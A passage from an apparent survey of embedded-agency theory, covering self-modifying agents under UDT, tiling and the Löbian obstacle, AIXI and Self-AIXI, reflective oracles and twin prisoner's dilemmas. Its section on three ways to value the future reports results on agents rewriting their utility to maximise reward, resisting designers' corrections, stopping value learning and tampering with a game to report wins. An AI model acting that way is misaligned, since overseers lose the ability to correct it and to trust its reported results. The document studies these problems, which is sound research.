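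The two-button problem violates the assumption. An agent that expects to press red in the other round also presses red in this one and earns $5. Pressing green in both rounds is the better policy because it would earn $10, but each green press looks worse on its own.

Suppose the first round also has a soldering iron beside the buttons, so the agent can press green and wire itself to press green in the second round. In a fair world this is worth 10, and UDT 1.0 does both. Without the new wiring, its later self would have had no such reason to press green. Rewiring lets an agent that chooses its responses one at a time coordinate them, as UDT 1.1 does from the start.

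Agents can also violate the assumption when their responses don't need coordinating. Suppose the robot at the workbench uses UDT 1.0 and hasn't worked out what it will do when the bell rings. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to opening the door, whatever it does at the bench. Walking past is then worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, while soldering is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so it solders. But the robot would have opened the door anyway, because that was always the better response to the bell, so soldering lowers its payoff by 1 without changing its response.

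Policy Coordination also excludes this case, by requiring the robot to have a high enough opinion of its own decisions. Demski and colleagues call this requirement "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They want the robot to reach this belief by reasoning about how it makes decisions instead.

### Reasoning about one's own rule

Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five other assumptions. The first is that each self-modifying action, or soldering, changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot install a further self-modification. The second, a finer version of fairness, is that soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot would later respond as the soldering would have made it respond.

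The other three concern what the robot believes about itself. Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires it to be certain that it uses UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions the rule will select. Action Coordination requires it to be certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair of earlier and later responses, where the earlier one involves no soldering. Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to expect at least as much value from "I will later do whatever belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which action that was. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)

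The proof compares the value of soldering with the value of the best action that involves no soldering:

value of soldering

= value of pretending, given that the later response is the forced one

≤ value of the best pair of responses

≤ value of the best first action, given that the later response is whatever belongs to the best pair

= value of the best first action, given that the later response is whatever looks best on its own

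= value of the best first action.

The first line uses fairness. The second only replaces two particular responses with the best two available. The last three lines use faith, coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure, in that order.

For the robot at the workbench, the best pair of actions is to walk past and then open the door, which is worth 5. If the robot knows that it will do whatever is best when the bell rings, and has faith in that choice, it must also value walking past at 5. It then has no reason to give up 1 for the soldering. The robot that valued walking past at 3 lacked either that knowledge or that faith.

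Action Coordination still fails in the two-button problem if the agent expects to press red, because red looks best on its own while green belongs to the best pair. An agent that gives green a probability above 1/3 satisfies this assumption and presses green. A fourth theorem, in an appendix by Demski and colleagues, makes the simpler assumption that learning one response never changes which other response is best. That excludes the two-button problem entirely, because even an agent that confidently expects to press green would switch to red if it learned that it had pressed red in the other round.

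Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on soldering is severe. Real changes to a program's code would alter many responses at once. They expect that a better proof could relax the limit considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently can never observe all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether permanent changes are a good idea.

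### A successor that one can't predict

The Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013 and named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, motivates the move from UDT 1.1 to UDT 1.0. It says that a result about trust should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. For example, a chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would play as well as the stronger one. If a weaker program trusts a stronger one, it must do so based on something more general, such as knowing that the stronger program searches for winning moves.

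The third theorem meets this requirement only in part. The robot doesn't need to know its later action, but its estimate of that action's value must be as high as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle. They also point out that the robot must have expectations about its own expectations, which takes special mathematical tools. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski describes one such tool, reflective oracles, which let Bayesian agents form hypotheses about themselves. But an agent with a reflective oracle can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so it can predict its successor.

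Researchers first studied tiling in formal logic, which already had the tools for self-reference. Suppose a robot acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, it wants to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem stops it from proving this in general. The theorem shows that a sufficiently strong consistent system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The robot would therefore have to prove the safety of each future action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think for itself. It could instead give the successor weaker axioms, whose proofs it can trust, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

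LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. James Payor, working within logic in a post carried by the podcast *LessWrong (30+ Karma)*, gets a simple kind of tiling by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no positive result about tiling. Demski and colleagues try to supply one with their theorems. Demski has since lost interest in the logical approach. He would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property, and that the property tiles under reasonable assumptions, than demand a proof for every action.

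Demski and colleagues warn that an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows would have a terrible prior, because that prior consists of its opinions before it has had time to think. An agent using UDT would follow that prior. They explain what they want instead with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the mugger's coin has an unknown bias. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts.

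Suppose first that, after tails, the mugger bases the prize on what the agent would have done if the same practice tosses had been followed by heads. The agent should pay $10 for the chance of $100 if the probability of heads, given the practice tosses, is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, that probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. Now suppose instead that the probability of getting the prize is the agent's overall probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Then the agent should pay whatever it saw, because its response to one sequence of practice tosses also affects its chance of the prize when the tosses come out differently.

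So UDT uses the practice tosses exactly when the mugger does. Demski and colleagues would like an agent with limited computing power to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, ignoring them only when that helps. They don't yet know how to build one. It isn't even clear what should count as an observation for an agent that changes its mind by thinking. One candidate is its entire state of belief, but a full description of that state is too large for the agent to have a considered opinion about. They suggest several repairs, which they describe as preliminary.

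Later work removes some of the idealisation. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), which drops the special class of self-modifying actions. The agent thinks that any action has some chance of disrupting its computation, as a real robot might damage its circuits by falling down the stairs. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, addresses the assumption behind the chess comparison. If the agent undervalues its own future choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then soldering can look better than not soldering by at most ε. According to the notes, the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that keeps learning, provided that it tries every relevant combination of actions often enough, so this result would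 not help a robot that meets the workbench only once.

According to MATS, a research training programme, Demski's current project returns to agents that do update. Demski is studying when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. The first reasoner represents human science and philosophy, and the second represents AI.

### Three ways to value the future

In all these theorems, the robot keeps the same utility function, and so the same goals. But an agent with access to its own code could change its utility function as well. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would resist such a change, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent resists depends on how it calculates the value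 of its future.

In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent values future events by the utility function it will have when they happen.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but forecasts its future actions as if its current policy would stay in place.
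- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and forecasts its actions from the policy that it will really have.

Their example is a chess program that earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every move. It discovers that the text interface will accept a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose that it expects an average reward of 0.2 a move if it plays properly, that each move counts nine tenths as much as the one before, and that it will earn nothing from its next move onwards if it stops caring about chess. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the three agents value the options as follows:

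| | Keep the utility function | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 2 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 2 | 2 |
| Realistic | 2 | 0.2 |

Only the realistic program has a reason not to give the command. The hedonistic program gives it, since no other future could be worth more than 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent's only goal is then to survive and enjoy its utility of 1, and it might be hard to stop. The ignorant program is indifferent. It predicts that it will keep playing good chess after the change, so it might give the command by accident, or damage its own circuits without expecting any harm.

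For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy may contain terrible responses to situations that never arise. Hibbard had proved an earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a strict gain. The 2016 theorem doesn't need this condition, so the agent's changes are harmless however it breaks ties.

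A realistic agent updates on everything it observes, yet it doesn't want to become a UDT agent, because the model excludes Newcomb's predictor. In the model, what the agent observes may depend on its past actions in the world, but not on its modifications or on what it would have done in other circumstances. If a predictor could fill a transparent box because of the agent's policy, a realistic agent would have the same motive as an evidential one to rewrite itself on Monday. Everitt and colleagues' result therefore shows that a realistic agent has no wish to make its goals easier, while the theorems about UDT show that a UDT agent has no wish to bind itself in advance.

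Designers don't always want an agent to keep its original goals, either. If they give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intend it to learn its utility function gradually, it will prefer to stop learning, because it judges the change by its current function. It may also remove its tendency to try actions that look inferior, even though it needs to try them to discover mistakes in its beliefs. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that the game reports a win whatever the program plays.

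The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the 2016 theorems as conditional results about idealised agents. It leaves open how the requirement to keep authorised goals would hold up in systems built on language models, which may repeatedly revise the process that improves them.

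## Sink or swim: a Bayesian agent that predicts its own actions

The robot at the workbench has no reason to rewire itself if it believes its later choices will be good. Demski and colleagues have to assume that an agent believes this, though it might also learn it from experience. If an agent predicts its own actions the way it predicts the weather, and it usually chooses well, it should come to expect good choices from itself. But it gets this evidence only in situations it enters, and it may avoid some situations because it doesn't trust itself in them.

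### An agent outside its world

Most work on this question starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler programs. At each step it sends the world an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis ν assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action. If w(ν) is the prior weight of a hypothesis, its weight after t steps is proportional to

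w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁, e₁, a₂) · … · ν(e_t | a₁, e₁, …, a_t).

AIXI then plans ahead, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the first action of the best plan. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a standard for other agents.

The product has a factor for every percept and none for the actions, so AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is simulating her. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic", because they exist outside their environment and seem to be made of different stuff.

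A Bayesian agent can include its own actions in its model by having each hypothesis assign probabilities to them too. In the kitten problem, a self-predicting agent that had petted the kitten would raise its probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.8, while AIXI would leave it at 0.5. Unlike AIXI, the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues does learn from its past actions.

### Choosing one action and predicting the rest

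An agent that predicts its own future actions doesn't need to plan them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, therefore gives it a one-step evidential rule. Let ξ be the agent's probability distribution over whole histories, actions included, and let the discount factors γ make later rewards count for less. After a history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest

E_ξ[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h, a].

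Without the discounting, one can write the same quantity step by step:

V(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [r + Σ_a′ ξ(a′ | h, a, e) · V(h, a, e, a′)].

The inner sum averages over the agent's possible next actions. An action-evidential agent (SAEDT) instead uses the action its policy prescribes, which is the best action because of time consistency. So SAEDT assumes it will choose well later, while Wyeth's agent relies on its own forecast of what it will do.

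Wyeth illustrates the danger with a case he calls "sink or swim", which he credits to a writer known as Diffractor. An agent wants to move from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability s, jumping is worth

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s,

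so it jumps only if s is above 0.5.

An agent with s = 0.4 stays on the island. Its forecast of what it would do in the water is wrong, because once there it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and swim. But it never gets into the water, so nothing it experiences can correct the mistake, and its prediction that it will stay is right every time. An agent that plans its whole sequence of actions values jumping at 1 and reaches the other island.

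Now let the agent rewrite itself, before it jumps, so that it is certain to swim. Then crossing is worth 1 less the cost of the rewrite, and the most it would pay depends on how much it trusts itself:

| Probability of swimming (s) | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Most it would pay for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
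| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that plans ahead doesn't pay for a rewrite, because it already expects to swim. A rewrite gets a distrustful agent across, but the agent still distrusts itself afterwards. It can attribute its swim to the rewrite, so it has learned nothing about what it would have done without one. If the rewrite wore off, the agent would pay for another before the next crossing.

Part of the trouble is that drowning is permanent, which makes the experiment too dangerous to try. Suppose a lifeguard rescues the agent if it sinks, so it loses only that day's payoff and can try again on a second day. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to being a swimmer, who always swims, and 0.6 to being a sinker, who never does. Staying on both days is worth 1. Jumping on the first day and then acting on the result is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so experimenting is better than staying. But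 an agent that predicts it will stay on the second day whatever happens values the first jump at only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because under the one-step rule information has value only if the agent expects its later self to use it.

AIXI can get stuck in a similar way, though never through doubt about its own later choices. *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* describes an AIXI whose prior favours a "Hell" world that punishes it for ever unless it keeps outputting "I am stupid". While it complies, it sees nothing that distinguishes Hell from the real world. If it gives Hell a probability of 0.999 and the highest possible value is 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.001, so it complies as long as it expects more than 0.001 from complying. The self-predicting agent can get stuck through such beliefs about the world as well as through doubt about its own later choices.

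### When distrust is justified

Wyeth accepts the risk because an agent doesn't always control its future actions. Samuel Alexander gave him the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose entering such a room is worth 1 if the robot then works properly, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 if it doesn't, while staying outside is worth 0.5.

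After a few visits, a self-predicting robot expects to work properly with a probability of about 0.3, so it stays outside. AIXI records its failures as actions it took but still assumes it will choose well next time, so it values entering at 1, goes back in and averages 0.3. Wyeth writes that for AIXI "deliberation crowds out prediction".

In both sink or swim and the radioactive room, the agent compares 0.5 with the probability that it will act as it should. Distrusting itself is a mistake in sink or swim, because the agent will be free to swim once it is in the water, but it is correct in the radioactive room, because the robot will not be in control there. A probability distribution over histories contains only how likely each action is, so it doesn't record this difference.

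Wyeth and Hutter had also devised a version of AIXI that handles both cases. At every step, this "hardened" AIXI works out which actions it must have chosen in the past and attributes any difference between those and what happened to the world. It can then learn that choosing to work in a radioactive room often leads to a different action, while still trusting itself to choose swimming. However, its choices remain outside its model, so they can't be evidence about, for example, what a copy of it will do.

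The hardened version also does better if something systematically swaps two actions. Suppose the robot turns right whenever it chooses "left", and vice versa. Hardened AIXI learns to choose "right" when it wants to turn left. The self-predicting robot has learned only that turning left brings reward, so it chooses "left" and turns right. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants when it has control, but it may be a problem in practice if a robot is miswired.

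If the corruption always leaves every action at least some fixed chance of happening, the self-predicting agent does well in the long run. It keeps seeing the results of all its actions, and Wyeth argues that its estimates of their values become accurate. With the same noise, the islander would eventually end up in the water and find out that it can swim.

### Joint AIXI and the copying world

An agent can trust its self-predictions only if it can learn to predict well, which is harder when its model includes its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct construction, Joint AIXI. It applies the same kind of universal prior to the entire sequence of actions and percepts, then plans ahead as SAEDT does. But no program among its hypotheses generates its actions, because AIXI-like agents are harder to compute than any of the worlds they consider. Part of the sequence may therefore follow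 no pattern that the agent can represent.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this could fail badly in a world where each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 after 0 and 1 after 1. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. For some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, though a human would see the pattern at once. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes, because its actions don't affect the weights of its hypotheses.

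Joint AIXI's prior always leaves some probability for the sequence to stop, so the probabilities of the next symbols add up to less than one. If one rescales them to add up to one, the agent learns every deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. In the copying world, then, the missing confidence must have gone to the sequence ending, not to the wrong symbol. Whether rescaling also works for worlds that involve chance is an open question.

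The theorem is also about the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions, and they don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever pick such actions itself. The result leaves Joint AIXI without the guarantees AIXI has, but it doesn't show that Joint AIXI would behave badly.

They also mention a compromise in which each hypothesis can use the agent's actions as evidence when it forecasts a percept. A hypothesis gains or loses weight only through its percept forecasts, so learning never depends on predicting AIXI's own choices. This mixture includes both causal and evidential ways of predicting.

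### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), proposed Self-AIXI, an agent with two separate models. One is a mixture ξ of possible worlds, and the other is a mixture ζ of policies that the agent might be following. The agent updates ζ by watching what it does, and takes the action with the highest value, assuming that ζ will supply all the later actions. Catt and colleagues wanted to know why game-playing systems such as MuZero do so well by learning to imitate the results of their own planning. They weren't trying to put the agent inside its world. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

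*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI has a model of itself but does not consider itself part of its environment. Self-AIXI's original definition also contains an ambiguity that matters for decision theory. One equation weights the possible policies by the agent's past actions, but not by the action it is considering. Suppose the islander thinks it is careful with probability 0.6 and reckless with probability 0.4. A careful agent jumps with probability 0.1 and then always swims, while a reckless one jumps with probability 0.9 and then always sinks. Under that equation, jumping is worth 0.6, so the agent jumps. If it counts the jump as evidence, the probability that it is careful falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 1/7, so it stays.

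In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues remark that the equation would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one. They think Catt et al. didn't intend this, because it conflicts with the rest of Catt et al.'s paper.

The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that its performance converges to AIXI's under a condition that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". If convergence held without this condition, it would answer the worry about self-trust, since AIXI always expects to choose well. Let the shortfall after a history be the value of acting optimally from then on, minus the value of acting as the agent predicts it will act. Roughly, the condition is that the shortfall after the worst one-step deviation is less than 1/γ times the shortfall on the agent's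 actual path, where γ is the one-step discount factor.

The islander violates this condition. Suppose that staying gives a reward of 0.5 a day forever and that γ is 0.9. Jumping takes a day with no reward, after which swimming gives 1 a day and sinking gives 0. The best policy is to jump and then swim, which has a discounted average reward of 0.9 a day. An agent that gives swimming a probability of 0.4 values jumping at 0.36, so it stays and has a shortfall of 0.4. The condition then requires the shortfall after a jump to be less than 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, but that shortfall is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The condition holds only if the agent gives swimming a probability above 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and in that case the agent would jump anyway.

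Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds except in exotic cases, but it can fail for a swim between two islands, which doesn't seem very exotic. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". The calculation supports this objection in this case, since the condition holds exactly when the agent already trusts itself enough to do the right thing.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

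The theorem also requires Self-AIXI to give positive prior probability to the policy it actually follows. This is a form of the grain-of-truth condition, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993 for players who learn about each other in a repeated game. In general, a Bayesian agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to whatever generates its experience. Catt and colleagues assumed this for Self-AIXI without giving an example, but researchers now know how to meet this requirement.

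Examples are hard to find because an agent that could compute its own next action could also take a different one. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles, which answer questions of the form "is the probability that this program prints A greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

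A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to print A, and then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print B, and if it always answered no, the program would always print A, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program prints A with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. There is no contradiction, because nobody can use the oracle to find out a probability exactly.

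Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which supplies the missing example. An ordinary program can approximate at least one reflective oracle more and more closely, but it can't determine how close it is. There are many reflective oracles, and nothing singles out one as correct. Wyeth and colleagues still consider it reasonable for a single agent to use one oracle for both itself and its world.

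An oracle also fixes Joint AIXI's problem, because the agent's actions now come from a policy among its hypotheses and no longer look adversarial. Wyeth calls the resulting agent, which has a single model of actions and percepts and follows the one-step rule, self-reflective AIXI. He shows that, given a shared oracle, its prior agrees up to a constant factor with that of Self-AIXI, which has separate models of the two. A program can combine any model of the world with any model of the agent, so the single model gives every such combination some weight. Conversely, the single model splits into forecasts of percepts and forecasts of actions, and each part is already among Self-AIXI's hypotheses. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

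None of this is enough to make the islander jump into the water. An agent whose prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the truth some positive probability, learns to predict what follows the actions it actually takes. The oracle guarantees that the prior gives some probability to the truth about what the agent would do after jumping, but if the agent never jumps, nothing raises that probability.

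### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to replace Catt and colleagues' condition with one that is easier to interpret. His theorem concerns a self-reflective AIXI in a deterministic world. It is supposed to show that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent comes within ε of the best possible value if it gives probability at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis "this is the true world, and I follow my own rule". An agent would then only need to be nearly sure that it follows the one-step rule, without assuming that the rule works well.

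The idea is plausible because it works when the trust is complete. An agent that knows the world and how its rule responds in every situation can see that it would swim, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. Wyeth expected an agent with slightly less trust to do only slightly worse.

He has since added a note that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are roughly right for every action, but they can be far too low for actions it doesn't take. He doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

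Sink or swim shows how it fails. Suppose the islander's rule tells it to stay, and it assigns probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows its rule in the true world and 0.01 to a strange hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. Under the first hypothesis, jumping has probability zero. Conditional on jumping, only the strange hypothesis remains, so the islander is certain that it would sink. It therefore values jumping at 0, and its rule tells it to stay, as we supposed. It gets 0.5 when it could have had 1, and reducing the 0.01 to a millionth wouldn't help. The agent's trust in itself disappears as soon as it considers doing something it wouldn't do. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which would take the best action only if cosmic rays struck it, has the same problem.

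Wyeth suggests that the theorem might be repaired with "cooperative oracles", which are, roughly, consistent oracles chosen so that the agents relying on them do well. They might help because the islander's problem has two consistent solutions: it stays because it expects to sink if it jumps, or it jumps because it expects to swim. A cooperative oracle would ideally select the second. But *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* notes that the existing results on cooperative oracles use a different setting from the usual results on reflective oracles. A theorem that would link the two forms of oracle also requires each player's strategy to be continuous. A rule that always picks the best action isn't continuous, because a tiny change in the estimates can change which action it picks.

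The theorem still appears to be unrepaired. Wyeth posted about twenty more pieces between late July 2025 and mid-August 2026, and none has a title indicating a new proof.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a related result without the off-policy condition by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI follows the usual rule most of the time, but with probability τ it picks an action at random. If its policy and its world are among its hypotheses, it eventually comes within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on τ.

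Random actions help because they prevent the agent's trust from disappearing. Let τ be 0.02, so that an islander whose rule is to stay still jumps with probability 0.01. If it gives the strange hypothesis a probability of 0.001, its probability that it follows its own rule, given that it jumps, is

0.999 × 0.01 / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

In the water, the agent would follow its rule and swim with probability 0.99. Jumping is therefore worth about 0.90, more than the 0.5 from staying, so a rule of staying is no longer consistent and the agent jumps. If the strange hypothesis had a probability of 0.01, jumping would be worth only 0.49 by the same calculation, and the agent could still get stuck until it learned more about itself. So in this example, an agent that explores will jump if it trusts itself enough, as Wyeth had hoped.

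The guarantee compares the agent's prospects only with the best that is still possible after what has happened so far. Once the islander has drowned, every policy is worth 0, so they all count as optimal. An agent that keeps acting at random will also eventually take any fatal action that remains available. Catt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents that meet the strongest standards of this sort are certain to die, which is partly why they settled for a weaker standard.

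Kim and Lee mainly study another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the world. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, picks the action with the highest prediction and occasionally explores. AIQI has the same kind of guarantee when it learns from its own behaviour. The guarantee can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour, because it then learns how good an action is when that agent makes the later choices. If AIQI learned only from an islander who always jumped and sank, it would conclude that jumping was worth 0, however well AIQI itself could swim.

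### Choosing a whole policy with a universal prior

The islander's problem would not arise for an agent that chose its whole policy at once, since "jump, then swim" is the best policy. This suggests an updateless version of AIXI, which would rank complete policies using a universal prior. In one design, the programs that simulate possible worlds can query the agent's policy to find what it would do after any series of observations. This allows them to contain predictors, but several problems arise.

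If the agent chooses its response to each series of observations separately, it can get stuck, as UDT 1.0 does with the two buttons. With infinitely many possible observations, finding the best combination of responses is much harder than comparing two colours.

Randomizing can also lower the agent's reward. Suppose a world queries the agent's policy twice on the same observation and gives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Always going left or always going right earns 1, but tossing a coin earns only 0.5 on average, because the coin is tossed separately for each query. In ordinary game theory, mixing two equally good actions is as good as choosing either one. For that to hold here, the agent would have to toss the coin once and use the result for every query. Reflective oracles don't work like this, since they may give different answers to the same query.

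One could store the first answer and repeat it, but a simulated world may make infinitely many queries without finishing its step, and then the agent can't recover the stored answers. Another idea is an oracle that draws a complete policy at random before anything happens. The usual proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some set of answers is consistent with itself. The theorem requires the space of candidates to be compact, which means roughly that any infinite sequence of candidates keeps coming arbitrarily close to some candidate. The space of random complete policies is not compact, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof does work for finitely many players with finitely many moves.

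Even if somebody solved these problems, the universal prior might still lead the agent to act terribly. *In defense of open minded UDT* includes an exchange about whether a UDT agent with a broad prior would "obey random imperatives from imaginary Gods" instead of learning. The reply is that any Bayesian agent could have the same problem. It might believe, for example, that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and nothing it sees during its life would refute this. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* likewise blames the prior, and expects that one could construct similar examples for UDT.

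The reply is right about gods who care only about what the agent does in their own worlds. A UDT agent and an updating agent would both eat the apple after seeing proof that their world has no such god. But some gods would reward a policy of refusing apples even after seeing the proof. An updating agent would still eat apples then, while a UDT agent may refuse them for the rest of its life, which is an example of Wyeth's tax to other universes. A universal prior contains programs for countless such gods with conflicting demands, so the UDT agent's behavior would depend on exactly how the prior weighted them.

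## Copies in a prisoner's dilemma

An agent that predicts its own actions can also learn about agents that resemble it. The simplest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, which David Lewis discussed in 1979. An agent and an exact copy of it each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are below, and the copy's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
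|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

If the copy cooperates with probability q, CDT assigns cooperating a value of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and defecting a value of 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so two copies that follow CDT both defect and get 0 each.

Let m be an evidential agent's probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating is worth m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1, and defecting is worth 2(1 − m). EDT therefore recommends cooperating if m is above 3/4.

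Playing against a copy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose both players cooperate with the same probability c but make their random choices independently. The post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) works out what EDT then recommends. An agent that knows c exactly learns nothing about the copy from its own choice, so it defects. An agent that knows only that c is either 0 or 1 is certain that the copy will match it, so it cooperates. If every value of c is equally likely, m is only 2/3 and the agent defects. In general, if μ is the agent's average estimate of c, it cooperates when

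Var(c) > ½ · μ(1 − μ).

An evidential agent therefore cooperates with its copy only if it is sufficiently unsure what kind of agent it is. With full self-knowledge, EDT leads to the same choice as CDT, as in the tickle defence.

### Beliefs about whole universes

What an agent comes to do by learning depends on what it learns about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers mainly at Google, studies self-predicting agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, which may contain other agents. The agent's forecast ρ is the average of these universes λ, weighted by its beliefs w. After history h and action a, the weight of each universe is

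w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The agent then plans like an action-evidential agent (SAEDT), using ρ(e | h, a) to predict its next percept. The researchers chose this over CDT partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation. They also note that today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

Suppose every universe is deterministic, so each one settles what the agent will do and what reward it will get. Before a one-round game, the agent gives probability 0.4 to a universe where both players cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where only one cooperates. Conditioning on cooperating removes the universes where the agent defects. The copy then cooperates with probability 0.8, and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Conditioning on defecting gives an expected reward of 0.2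 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent cooperates.

The agent acts as if it were choosing which universe to live in, although its choice was part of that universe all along. Each new percept rules out universes that don't fit it, however rewarding they would have been, so this is less like wishful thinking than it looks.

The paper's convergence theorem makes this precise. Let υ be the true universe, including the agent. The theorem assumes a grain of truth, in the sense that for some constant C > 0,

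ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every history h.

This holds whenever the prior gives υ a positive weight. The agent's forecasts of the entire future then converge with probability one to the true probabilities, for both its own actions and what it observes. The world doesn't have to be stationary, so the other agents can be learning too. The proof applies a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

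The researchers satisfy this assumption with reflective oracles and a related oracle of their own. The agent must also give every action a nonzero probability. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes.

### When the copies cooperate

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the other players' policies stay fixed. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and Lehrer showed that Bayesian players with a grain of truth approach Nash equilibria in repeated games, if they don't treat their own choices as evidence about the other players.

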